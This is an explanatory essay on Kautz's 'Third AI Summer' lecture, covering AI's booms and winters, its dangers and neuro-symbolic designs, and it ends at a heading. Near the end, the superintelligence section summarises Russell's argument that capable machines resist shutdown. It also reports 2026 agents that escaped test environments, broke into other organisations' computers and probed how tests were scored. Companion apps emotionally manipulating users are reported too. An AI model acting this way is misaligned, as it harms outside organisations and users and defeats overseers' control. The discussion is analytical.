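# Henry Kautz's lecture "The Third AI Summer": AI's booms and winters, its dangers, and neuro-symbolic AI

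## Kautz's history of AI's summers and winters, and why he doubted a third winter

"The Third AI Summer" is a lecture on the past, dangers and future of artificial intelligence (AI). The American computer scientist Henry Kautz gave it in New York on 10 February 2020, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. *AI Magazine* printed an expanded version in 2022. The title refers to the way AI researchers describe their field's history in seasons. An AI summer is a period of fast progress, plentiful money and high expectations, and an AI winter is the period of lost funding and commercial collapse that follows. Kautz counted two of each before the present boom, which he thought would probably not end in a third winter.

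Kautz had spent his working life close to the events he described. He finished his doctorate in 1987, the last year of the second summer by his chronology, and went to AT&T Bell Laboratories to work on a kind of AI that was going out of fashion. His subject was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the yes-or-no variables in a formula can be set so that the whole formula is true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so 100 variables give about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to try. In 1992 he and Bart Selman showed how to turn planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, into a satisfiability problem. A year later they published a method that starts from a guessed setting and repairs it one variable at a time.

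He later served as AAAI's president, and from 2018 to 2022 he directed the division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that funds AI research, with a budget of $230 million. He was therefore distributing some of the research money when he forecast that it would keep flowing. That is a reason to be slightly suspicious of his forecast, though few people knew more about where the money was going.

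### The first summer, 1948–1966

The dates are in Kautz's (2021) slides, *The Third AI Summer*, from when he repeated the talk for a summer school in Taipei. He labelled the first summer "Irrational Exuberance", and the label is fair. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years".

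The hopes failed, but Kautz's history is mostly about the ideas that survived. One is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The program learns the weights from examples. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had a single layer of adjustable weights, which is too little for some very easy tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training several layers at once required another method, backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Kautz dates that method to 1974 and 1986, long after the summer that produced the idea. Another surviving idea is that behaviour comes from an agent and its environment together, which Kautz traced to William Grey Walter's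 small wheeled "tortoise" robots.

Symbolic AI was the rival approach, and for decades the dominant one. A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit statements ("every dog is an animal") and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. Kautz credited the first summer with this way of representing knowledge and with efficient combinatorial search, which looks for a solution among a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Chess programs do this when they search through moves and replies, and so do satisfiability solvers. An efficient search avoids looking at most of the combinations, for instance by discarding every extension of a partial solution that already breaks a rule.

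### How cold was the first winter?

Kautz dated the first winter from 1967 to 1977 and blamed research funders. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) cut its support after speech recognition and an autonomous tank failed to work, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required it to stop funding undirected basic research. In Britain, the cause was a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Kautz wrote in the 2022 article that Parliament had commissioned the report and that all public funding for AI in Britain then ended. In his slides, he wrote "Complete dismantling of AI research in UK".

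Neither part of that claim is correct. Parliament was not involved in commissioning the report. On the opening page of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a volume setting out the dispute, Lighthill explained that the chairman of the Science Research Council, the public body that gave out grants, wanted a view from someone outside the field. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* named the chairman as Brian Flowers.

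It is harder to settle why the council wanted the report. Lighthill mentioned a rising number of grant applications. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) attributes the request to worry that British AI was not delivering what it had promised. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, wrote that the council wanted the report because it had heard about quarrels among senior researchers at Edinburgh, the country's leading centre. Howe ran one of the groups there, so he knew of the quarrels at first hand. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers and concluded that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start.

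Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He respected advanced automation and the use of computers to study the nervous system, but attacked the work meant to join them into a single science of intelligence, which he called "building robots". His technical complaint was that search worked on toy problems but failed on larger ones because of the combinatorial explosion. He praised one program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discussed and rearranged a simulated table of blocks in ordinary English, but Agar records that he added, "One swallow does not make a summer".

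British AI suffered after the report but was far from dismantled. Edinburgh reviewed its work, decided in 1974 to keep AI research, and put most of it into a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which began teaching undergraduates that same academic year. David Warren's implementation of the logic programming language Prolog, built there, later influenced Japan's national computing programme. The robot Freddy II, which could assemble a toy from a heap of parts, ran until 1976. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, call the years after the report lean and count only four academic staff in the department by 1979. Funding returned with the government's Alvey programme in 1983, and Howe saw the staff grow from 4 to 15. Geoffrey Hinton, who would later help start Kautz's third summer, finished his thesis at Edinburgh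 in 1977.

A more radical objection is that there was no first winter at all. The historian Thomas Haigh argued this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. He found that the field was growing in the 1970s. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when it included one in eleven of the society's members. The leading international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977. Haigh also explains the American cuts differently. He dates the decisive law to 1973 and traces it to a worry, prompted by the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research, and he argues that disappointment with AI had little to do with it.

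Membership measures interest, not funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on Pentagon contracts may well have suffered. Researchers from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs, so Kautz's first winter looks like a real squeeze on a few famous places that the field came to remember as affecting everyone. Kautz's own dating also raises some doubt about the first winter. His slides start the second summer in "19[67]8", meaning either 1968 or 1978. He dates Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, to 1968. If the second summer began then, the first winter lasted about a year.

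### Expert systems and the second winter

Kautz named the second summer "Knowledge is Power". Researchers had found that general reasoning achieved little without a great deal of specific knowledge, so they built expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as if-then rules. A general program, the inference engine, then chained the rules to reach a conclusion. When the conclusion was wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule, asked the specialist again and fixed it.

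The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker DEC. XCON turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a full list of compatible parts. Kautz writes in the article that it cut this job from as much as 90 days to about 90 minutes. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first release had 480 rules and that DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

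Kautz saw the lasting insight of these years as the idea that one can model expert knowledge, either by interviewing people or by inducing rules from data, as decision-tree learning began to do in 1986. He dated the end of the summer to 1987 and gave three causes: expert systems cost too much to maintain, the market for specialized AI workstations collapsed, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers around Prolog, failed.

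Haigh agrees with Kautz here, calling this one "the real AI Winter", and his figures support Kautz's first cause especially well. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems and their rules. Expert systems were sold as a replacement for scarce experts, but they required a new kind of scarce expert that few companies could afford. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which left the laboratory at about the same time, also through start-ups close to universities. Database companies such as Oracle found a lasting market. Both products were surrounded by hype, so hype alone can't explain why only expert systems collapsed.

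The phrase "AI winter" also dates from this period. At AAAI's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale (no relation to the McDermott who designed XCON) described a worst case in which the start-ups fail, the governments pull out and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people were calling this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

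The last part of his scenario matters for judging any later forecast, because even the real second winter was partly a decline in use of the term "artificial intelligence". Kautz dates that winter's end to 2011, and by Haigh's count, printed references to artificial intelligence had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010. But neural network researchers had kept working under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

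### Deep learning and the argument against a third winter

Kautz's slides date the third summer from 2012, with a question mark for its end. The event of 2012 was AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered in a yearly contest for recognizing what is in a photograph. A program could offer five labels for each picture and failed if the right one was not among them. AlexNet failed on about 16% of the pictures, and the best competitor on about 26%. It used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The core ideas were decades old, but since then computers had become faster and the web had arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that before the web there was not enough digital data to train such networks for most purposes.

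Kautz drew two insights from deep learning. The first is that a deep network learns intermediate levels of description, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Older machine learning used only two levels, with people choosing the features of a picture and the program learning to sort pictures by them. The second is that a network can capture similarity by representing each word or image as a long list of numbers, treated as a point in space, with related concepts near one another. Kautz thought reasoning by similarity was vital in most real situations, and he stressed that probability theory does not capture it.

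Kautz expected the hype to fade, but not research funding or commercial support. He thought these would last because AI already solved enough practical problems to cover its costs, and one of his slides is headed "It Just Works".

Kautz offered two possible explanations for why deep learning works. One is that neural networks may have captured some general principles of intelligence without resembling people. He compared them to the octopus, a clever animal that lives about three years, lays 70,000 eggs and could hardly be expected to understand a human being. But he added that an octopus's brain is more like ours than any deep learning system is.

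The other possibility is that the world is far more predictable than anyone had supposed. His example was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, which was trained only to predict the next word. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with several paragraphs of a plausible news report, in which a Dr. Pérez offered theories about the animals' origin. Kautz found it "truly unreasonable" that "statistical monkeys at typewriters" could write coherent prose.

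Kautz's forecast does not depend on which explanation is right, and this makes it stronger than it first looks. Companies bought relational databases without needing a theory of mind. The forecast does require the systems to remain worth their cost, and Kautz might have made more of an advantage that neural networks have here. XCON became a burden because people had to write and repair its rules. A neural network gets its equivalent of rules from data, which mostly removes the expense that made expert systems fail, though other expenses replace it, above all computing power.

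Kautz did not rule out another winter. In his 2021 slides, he wrote only that winter "might not" return. In the 2020 abstract of *The Third AI Summer*, he still listed "disillusionment and retrenchment" among the dangers, brought on as before by hype and too narrow a scientific focus.

### The winter that others expected

Many people around 2020 saw signs of a third winter. In his 2018 essay "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way", the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski argued that deep learning was giving smaller and smaller gains for rapidly growing amounts of computing, and that self-driving cars, the application with the most money and pride at stake, were not arriving. Drew McDermott had likewise put the failure of the 1980s' autonomous vehicles near the top of his worst case. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), held that deep learning alone would never yield systems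 people could trust. Such critics could also point to errors by GPT-2, which gave the unicorns four horns in the full sample that OpenAI published.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also expected a winter, in *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), but he meant something milder: the stage at which business and the media stop exaggerating and come to terms with what the technology can do. Kautz expected that too, so much of the disagreement in 2020 was about whether to call it a winter.

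Kautz's forecast rules out a research winter but not a market correction. In a market correction, share prices fall, lenders get nervous and weak companies close. In a research winter, scientists lose their grants and posts, students stay away, and people rename their projects to get them funded. Both happened at once in the late 1980s.

Kautz has been right about commercial support by a wide margin. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026); its chatbot, ChatGPT, did not exist when Kautz gave the lecture. Reuters reported in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Companies kept paying for more computing despite the diminishing returns Piekniewski described. Hype also increased, though Kautz had expected it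 to fall.

The same Reuters report is also the best evidence that a correction could come. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one company to spread to others, and it judged that share prices still looked stretched on some measures even after recent falls. The Bank was warning about debt and prices, and did not suggest that the technology had stopped working. A crash of that sort would not by itself refute Kautz, since the dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many companies without producing an internet winter.

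His forecast has come closest to failing over public research funding. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF, where Kautz had run the AI division three years earlier, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. The foundation had already cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. The administration named AI as a priority to protect, and in January 2026 Congress refused most of the cut and settled on about $8.75 billion. Nobody proposed these cuts out of disappointment with AI, but if Haigh is right, disappointment did not drive the American law of 1973 either. The argument that "it just works" is a good answer to a critic like Lighthill, but it does not give a government that wants to spend less on universities a reason to keep funding them.

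Haigh attributes early AI's fragility to its concentration in a few well-connected laboratories, its dependence on large, expensive computers, and its lack of products that could attract other sponsors. AI now has such products, and Kautz's whole case against a third winter rests on them. The other two conditions have returned on a far greater scale. A small number of companies do the most expensive research, on computers they partly pay for with borrowed money. A bad enough year in the bond market could now cut off funding even to a laboratory whose systems work, much as a change of mind at one agency could in the 1970s.

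## The AI dangers Kautz thought real, and those he thought exaggerated

In the lecture's abstract, Kautz called the stakes of the third summer "incalculably higher" than before, because AI now worked well enough for people to use it "to eliminate human freedom and dignity", and he said some already were. Expert systems that failed wasted their owners' money, but a secret police force can use a system that works. Kautz did not think a dystopia inevitable, and thought the same progress might bring unprecedented prosperity and freedom.

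Kautz's slides headed "AI for Bad" pair three dangers then in the news with three he considered greater. He thought people should worry more about software that infers their beliefs than about face recognition, more about "fake friends" than about fake news, and more about robots that mine the deep sea than about autonomous weapons. He ranked these dangers by argument, without estimating how likely each one was or how many people it would hurt. Harms as different as civilian deaths and damage to the seabed would also be hard to measure on one scale.

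### Inferring beliefs from phone data

Kautz thought the concern about facial recognition was exaggerated because phones already reveal more about people. In December 2019, the New York Times described a leaked file of more than 50 billion location readings from the phones of 12 million Americans. The data was detailed enough for reporters to trace named people to their homes without using AI.

Kautz put the story on a slide beside two papers of his own. In "Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines" (2007), he and three colleagues built a model that learned from GPS data where and how a person usually travelled, and detected when the person had boarded the wrong bus. They meant it to help people with cognitive impairments travel alone. "Finding Your Friends and Following Them to Where You Are" (2012), written with Adam Sadilek and Jeffrey Bigham, is more worrying, because it showed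 that keeping your location private gives you limited protection if your friends publish theirs. Their program estimated where Twitter users with private locations were by treating friends who shared their locations as imperfect sensors.

Kautz saw a greater threat in models that predict people's moods, beliefs and intentions from both their movements and their online activity. He had worked on a benign version that looked for low self-esteem in young people's web searches, and a government could use the same method to look for disloyalty.

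His example of repression was Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Kautz pointed out that repressing a whole population is inefficient because it is expensive, radicalizes people who were no threat, and brings pressure from abroad. A state that could pick out individual "wrong-thinkers" would avoid most of these problems, and he feared it might last indefinitely.

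Xinjiang itself is awkward evidence for this, because the police there used prediction to choose people for mass detention rather than to replace it. They already had a system that combined checkpoint, phone and other records to flag suspicious people. According to a Chinese government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps.

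Another problem is that when dissidents are rare, even an accurate model can flag more loyal citizens than dissidents. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of ten million are committed dissidents, and a model correctly classifies 99% of dissidents and 99% of everyone else. It will find 9,900 dissidents, but it will also flag 99,900 loyal citizens, about ten for each dissident. A regime may not mind, since fear is useful to it, but it would again be radicalizing people who were no threat.

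Kautz gave a good reason to expect repression to become easier, but a weaker one to expect it to become permanent. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the great weakness of totalitarian regimes has been succession. After Stalin and Mao died, the next leaders relaxed their rule. Watching the public more closely would not fix that weakness unless someone also watched the leadership.

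### Is police face recognition better than an eyewitness?

Kautz thought the alarm over face recognition was excessive, even in policing. In the 2022 article he compared the technology with eyewitness testimony, using figures from the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to a large share of the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. If face recognition makes fewer mistakes than eyewitnesses do, the police should presumably use it.

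The most famous evidence against face recognition systems comes from programs that do a different task, sorting faces into male and female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three such commercial programs and found that they got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A face recognition program instead turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold.

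The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition itself. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The rate of false positives, in which a program mistakes two people for the same person, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people in good-quality application photographs, though several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. African American women had higher rates of false positives in searches of an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots, according to the summary reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

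However, some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports very small differences among the top-ranked algorithms in the latest tests. This evidence only partly supports Kautz's argument, because many products are biased but some avoid the problem.

His position is harder to defend when it comes to how detectives use the software. As Grother and colleagues explain, investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the culprit isn't in the database and every candidate is innocent. The size of the databases makes this worse. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) gives a false positive rate of 0.0001% on high-quality images,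 and reports that American police have access to collections of over 50 billion images. If that rate applies to each comparison of two faces, one search of 50 billion images would produce about 50,000 false matches, and a search with a grainy security camera picture would produce more.

An officer or a witness then has to choose among lookalikes. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler's review for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. In at least seven of the cases, police had put the computer's candidate into a photo line-up. The witness saw one face that software had selected for its resemblance to the culprit, among others that had not been selected that way, and naturally picked it. I think this is the decisive objection to Kautz's comparison. In these cases, face recognition led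 unreliable eyewitnesses to the wrong person instead of replacing them, and made one error look like two independent pieces of evidence.

Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, was one of the seven or more. Police arrested him in 2024 for a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home, based on a facial recognition match and a line-up. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), the police had searched licence-plate records and found no sign of his car near the scene, but did not tell the court. The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests by June 2026, which is few compared with the 3,750 or more state and local agencies that use the technology. But 15 is a minimum, because police have sometimes concealed a match from the court, and it can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches the agencies run.

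Judges and legislators have begun to demand other evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongly arrested man sue a detective, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Detroit's police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face-recognition match and a line-up, Indiana has a similar law, and more than 20 jurisdictions ban police use of the technology outright. The Innocence Project has joined the case of a man whom Reno police arrested after a casino's system matched his face (Burt, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026). Apart from the bans, Kautz could accept most of these rules, since they let police keep the tool but forbid lazy use of it.

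He also separated faces from beliefs too sharply. AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition technology* records an allegation from January 2026 that a US border agent claimed to have identified a legal observer near Minneapolis by face recognition. Three days later the government reportedly revoked the observer's membership of a trusted-traveller scheme. If the account is true, face recognition was the first step in the kind of repression Kautz feared, which takes little effort and targets one person.

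### Fake news and fake friends

When Kautz spoke, people worried that programs like GPT-2 would flood the world with false articles. Kautz answered that "Fake News is Old News". Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier later gave a reason for this view in "Misinformation Reloaded?" (2023). They argued that people who want false stories already have more than they can read, so a larger supply makes little difference.

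An AI posing as a friend can spread fake news, probably more effectively than a fake newspaper can. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

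Kautz mainly feared friendship with AI itself, which he thought companies would sell to lonely people and to children. This was a good forecast. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a companion. When the Pew Research Center asked about particular products later that year, 64% of teenagers used some chatbot but only 9% used Character.AI, the best-known service built around invented personalities.

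Whether companions do harm is less clear, and the experiments point in different directions:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness" (2025) | Short sessions with a companion, a person or YouTube videos, and a separate week-long study | The companion relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, and more than videos |
| Guingrich and Graziano, "A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use" (2025) | 183 adults; ten minutes a day with a companion or word games, for 21 days | No significant effect on social health or relationships |
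| Fang and colleagues, "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025) | 981 adults; four weeks of ChatGPT by text or one of two voices, on personal, impersonal or free topics | Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |

Critics of companions quote the last result, but the experimenters assigned the voice and the topic and let people decide how long to talk, so it may be that lonely people talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. All three studies tested adults, so they provide almost no evidence about Kautz's worry about children.

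The way companies design the products supports him better. In "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or used a similar tactic. In the researchers' experiments, such replies increased further conversation by up to 14 times. Companies that earn money from users' attention have a reason to design apps this way.

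The worst outcomes have led to lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A federal judge let the case proceed, the company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. New York and California now require companion services to have procedures for users who mention suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires services to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It is easier to show in a lawsuit that someone was using a product before a tragedy than that the product caused it. Still, of Kautz's three substitutions, this one has held up best.

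### Autonomous weapons and deep-sea mining

Human Rights Watch, which supports a ban on autonomous weapons, has long argued that a machine can't judge whether an attack justifies the civilian deaths it would cause, and that nobody would clearly be responsible when it got this wrong. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, also supports a ban, and stresses how many people such weapons could kill. He argues that killing a million people takes an army as long as a person has to choose each weapon's target. If the weapons chose their own targets, a small group could release a million cheap drones and have them pick victims by age or ethnicity.

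Kautz denied that keeping a human in the loop is what makes military AI ethical. He cited Larry Lewis, a former State Department adviser on civilian protection, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2020 that AI might make war safer for civilians. Soldiers often kill civilians because they mistake them for fighters, and software might catch the mistake. This is a fair reply to Human Rights Watch, but it hardly answers Russell's argument, because Lewis had in mind an army that wants to spare civilians and Russell is worried about everyone else who could buy the weapons.

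The war in Ukraine has since made it harder to keep a human in the loop, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Both sides have fitted some drones with software that can complete an attack without the pilot. The UN Secretary-General asked for a treaty on such weapons by 2026, but none is in force. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on the subject, with the United States and Russia both against.

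Kautz's substitute was deep-sea mining, which his slide calls "Autonomous Weapons of Environmental War". Companies want the potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt and manganese on the Pacific floor, at least four kilometres down. A machine crawls along the floor, sucks up the lumps with the top few centimetres of mud, and leaves a cloud of sediment. The lumps grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so the animals that live on them don't get their habitat back. For "Long-term Impact and Biological Recovery in a Deep-sea Mining Track", Daniel Jones and colleagues (2025) returned to a 1979 test site and found the tracks still visible, though some small animals had come back. After a larger trial in 2022, Eva Stewart and colleagues (2025) counted 37% fewer animals in the machine's tracks.

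Deep-sea mining has come closer since the lecture. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law that bypasses the International Seabed Authority. That UN-linked body regulates the deep seabed and is still arguing over its mining rules. About 40 countries want a moratorium or a ban.

Kautz saw a real danger early, but it is doubtful how much of it is due to AI. The collector in the 2022 trial was a tracked vehicle that people steered from a ship. The design that relies most on AI, from the company Impossible Metals, hovers above the mud and picks up lumps one by one, using cameras to avoid any with visible animals. The company advertises it as the gentler method. Kautz noted that AI is also "a big part of the defense of oceans".

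### What he set aside: superintelligence

The three pairs leave out the danger that many AI researchers now discuss most, the loss of control over machines more capable than people. Kautz had read *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book on the subject, but held that superintelligence was nowhere near. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a similar but more cautious position, that policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent harms and prepare for the larger risk as general AI approaches.

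Russell argues that engineers build machines to achieve a fixed objective, but nobody can write down everything people care about. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. It will also resist being switched off, whatever its task, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Greater ability makes this worse. Nate Soares, who shares Russell's fear, told PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that as chess programs improve, it becomes harder to predict their next move and easier to predict who will win.

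Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the owner allows the action only if it is good, the average is 6. This gives the machine a reason to leave the off switch alone, provided that the owner judges well and the machine really is unsure.

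Russell answered people who said the problem was far away with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report and, within a day, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts' belief that a breakthrough is far off is weak evidence when one new idea might be enough to produce it. AI has also progressed much faster over the past six years than most experts expected, so "nowhere near" is harder to defend than it was in 2020.

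Several times in 2026, AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, went beyond the limits their developers had set. Some got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. In the largest case, the evaluator METR judged in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents were not superintelligent, and people found out and stopped them. But they treated a restriction as an obstacle to a goal, as Russell predicted machines with badly specified objectives would. Kautz's reply about timing gives no reason to think that only machines cleverer than us would behave this way.

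## Kautz's six designs for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Kautz devoted the last part of the lecture to what AI researchers should build next. He began with a disagreement between Marcus and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and one of the founders of deep learning. Marcus and Davis had argued in *Rebooting AI* that deep learning had reached a plateau and that further progress needed the explicit knowledge and reasoning of symbolic AI, and Marcus had been arguing the point with LeCun on Twitter. Kautz reduced their exchange, with admitted "artistic license", to Marcus insisting that AI systems need to perform symbolic reasoning and LeCun answering that he has been working on it.

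Kautz called this "violent agreement". He thought both sides wanted to combine the two traditions and that the open question was the architecture, meaning which part runs the other and what passes between them. This slightly overstated their agreement. Both wanted AI that could reason, but LeCun wanted networks that learned everything from data, while Marcus wanted to keep explicit symbols and rules.

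Kautz listed six designs for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In his notation, square brackets mark a subroutine, so A[B] means that A is the main system and calls B when needed.

### Symbolic Neuro symbolic

In this design, symbols go in, a neural network does all the processing, and symbols come out. GPT-2, for example, turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. Kautz called this deep learning's "Standard Operating Procedure".

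By this definition, an ordinary language model is neuro-symbolic, which makes the term very broad. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, a set of course slides from Arizona State University, goes through Kautz's list but mostly leaves this design out of the course.

### Symbolic[Neuro]

In this design, the main program is symbolic and calls a neural network to recognize patterns. Kautz's main example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo takes the current board as input and outputs a move. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation.

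AlphaGo searches a tree whose branches are moves and replies. It uses one network to estimate how likely a strong player would be to choose each move, and another to estimate who will win from a given position. The search repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current board, follow the most promising move at each position until reaching a position not yet in the tree.
2. Ask the networks about the new position. (The 2016 version also played a fast game to the end from there, and averaged the result with the network's estimate.)
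3. Pass the estimate back up the path, updating the average value of every move on it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The "most promising" move is the one with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + n), where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the first network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 81 times and move B 19 times, so N is 100. Move A has an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.4, so it scores about 0.60. Move B has a lower average, 0.50, and a lower probability, 0.3, but it scores 0.65 because it has been tried less often, so the search tries B next.

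DeepMind later measured how much the search contributes. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, reports that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the same network chose moves without it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

Kautz also put self-driving cars in this class. A network finds the lanes and pedestrians in the camera image, and a conventional program plans the route.

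### Neuro | Symbolic

A network can also convert raw data into symbols and pass them to a symbolic program, which completes the task. Kautz wrote this design with a vertical bar in the article and a semicolon in his 2021 slides. His example, from *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), was a system that answers questions about pictures of simple coloured solids.

The system takes a picture and a question, such as whether the red object left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte object. One network finds the objects in the picture and represents each as a vector. Another translates the question into a short program that finds the green cube, finds what is to its left, keeps the red object, finds the purple matte object and compares the two shapes. A symbolic executor then runs the program on the objects and answers "no" with a probability of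 0.98.

The system learns to recognise colours and write programs from whether its final answer is right, without being given the objects' colours or the correct programs. The vision network can learn this way because the executor handles probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts. The step "keep the red one" gives each object a number between 0 and 1, so a small change in the vision network makes a small change in the answer, and training can trace an error back through the executor to the network's weights. The program is a series of discrete choices, which can't change by small amounts, so the system tries out programs and makes the ones that led to right answers more likely.

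Mao and colleagues trained the system on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of the standard training set, and it identified the objects' properties with about 99% accuracy. According to *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), it also went directly from training on scenes with few objects and simple questions to handling more complex ones, where all the rival systems did markedly worse. But the pictures were computer-generated, and people had written the list of operations that the programs could use. The system could not have answered a question that needed an operation outside that list.

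The example doesn't fit Kautz's category perfectly. He described a cascade from network to reasoner, but during training information also flows from the reasoner back to the network. Mao and colleagues also called their executor "quasi-symbolic".

### Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro

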